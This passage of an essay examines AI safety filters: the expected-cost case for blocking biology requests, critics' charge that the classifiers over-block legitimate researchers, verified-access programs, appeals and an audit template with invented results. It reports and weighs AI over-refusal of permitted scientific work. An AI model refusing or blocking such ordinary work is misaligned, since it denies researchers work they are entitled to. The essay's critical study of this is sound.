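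Harmful requests in biology can also look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

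The case for accepting many false positives is a matter of expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If *H* is a million times *B*, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.999% likely to be innocent.

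A lot depends on the estimates of *H* and *B*. *H* should include only the extra harm that the model makes possible, so it is small if the attacker could get the same help from a textbook. *B* should include delays to vaccines and drugs, not just inconvenience to the biologist. Sending requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers *B*, because the biologist still gets an answer, and this can justify a broader filter.

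*Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026) summarizes an essay in which an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and poor public research. The biologist argues that because all technology is dual-use, Anthropic has to show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad in biology. This is a serious objection, because anyone allowed to assume a large enough *H* can use the formula to block almost anything. Anthropic offers evidence in its capability assessments, but it has an interest in the result, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

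Anthropic's best defense of the June filter is that without it, Fable 5 would have been delayed for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists could still use the company's other models, so the launch took nothing away from them. That defense gets weaker the longer the filter blocks their fields, because other researchers keep benefiting from better models while biologists don't. The filters also hurt Anthropic commercially. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters' interventions.

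This argument doesn't justify a forum deleting too many harmless posts, because a missed insult doesn't do a million times as much harm as a wrongly deleted post, though the harm can be real.

### Give verified users more access

Vetting users can give professionals access to a field without opening it to everyone. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give biologists access to Mythos models, which have looser safeguards than Fable. In late August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants, while other biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as open to vetted individuals and organizations, but only a set of US organizations had access. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life scientists to apply through the program.

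People without an institution to vouch for them, such as a retired virologist or a researcher between jobs, are the most likely to miss out. In an earlier document, Anthropic said it manually vetted users for exemptions from its classifiers by checking their "organizational legitimacy", their compliance with its policies and their information security. The new program may use different criteria, but an unaffiliated scientist would struggle to pass the check on organizational legitimacy. Small laboratories and universities in poorer countries may struggle to pass the one on information security.

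Eligibility rules that look reasonable can exclude many people. Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for scientists require a principal investigator, or someone equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution. That rule governs only discounts, but a company that used it for safeguards would exclude every scientist at a small biotech firm.

Verification also creates a new risk, because somebody could steal a verified account or misuse their own. Anthropic's main safeguard is monitoring. By default, it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. A company could offer unaffiliated researchers access to only one topic, with closer monitoring and references from two published scientists instead of an employer. An auditor should ask for approval rates and waiting times by country and type of employer, with abandoned applications included.

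### Open appeals

Appeals are expensive because people have to read them for as long as the filter runs. Appeals can correct mistakes that developers didn't foresee, but only for people who know about the block and feel safe complaining.

Appeals can therefore widen a gap. After the second check in the example above, the filter still wrongly blocks 300 of the group's messages and 980 of everyone else's. Suppose 10% of the group's blocked authors appeal, 40% of the other blocked authors do, and every appeal succeeds. The error rate is then 1.35% for the group and 0.06% for everyone else, and the ratio between them rises from 15 to about 23.

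An operator can reduce this problem by telling people when a filter has blocked them and letting them appeal without explaining who they are. It should also have reviewers read a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed. When many similar appeals succeed, the operator should change the filter. Facebook instead released adaptive clothing items one at a time.

Abusers appeal too, and hurried reviewers will release some of their posts. The operator should measure how often this happens and which groups those posts target. Appeals won't reveal abuse that the filter missed, so the forum also needs a way for people targeted by abuse to report it.

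### A template for the audit report

An audit report should show who gained from a repair, who didn't, and how much harm now gets through. Anthropic set similar standards when it invited grant applications for evaluations of chatbots and wellbeing. It asked applicants to state what counts as a pass or a failure, test for both excessive compliance and over-refusal, and check their graders against human experts.

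The report should also separate improvements in accuracy from changes in policy. In September, Anthropic announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from its decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which the older safeguards had restricted. The new policy may be better, but that part of the drop doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate at applying the old one.

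The completed template below uses invented results for the message filter and its second check. In this version, the group is speakers of a regional dialect.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Chat filter version 4 and second check version 1, at live settings, January 2027 |
| What counts as an error | Blocking a message the forum's rules allow, or allowing one they forbid. Five dialect speakers reviewed disputed messages in the dialect |
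| Groups tested | Dialect speakers and everyone else, with 2,000 harmless messages from each, one per author. Also 500 abusive messages aimed at each |
| Groups omitted, and why | Deaf users, who sent only 41 messages (tested with matched pairs instead). Nonbinary users, because the forum doesn't record gender |
| Harmless messages blocked | Dialect speakers: 3% before, 1.5% after. Everyone else: 1% before, 0.1% after |
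| Abuse missed | 20% before and 21.6% after, for abuse aimed at either group |
| Uncertainty (95% intervals, after the change) | Harmless messages blocked: 1.1% to 2.1% for dialect speakers, 0.03% to 0.4% for everyone else. Rate ratio: about 4 to 63. Abuse missed: 18% to 25% for each group |
| Changes made | Accuracy: added a second check for blocked messages. Policy: none |
| Who may still be left out | Dialect speakers, whom the second check helps less, and people who don't appeal |
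| Next test | July 2027, or sooner if the filter, the second check or the forum's rules change |
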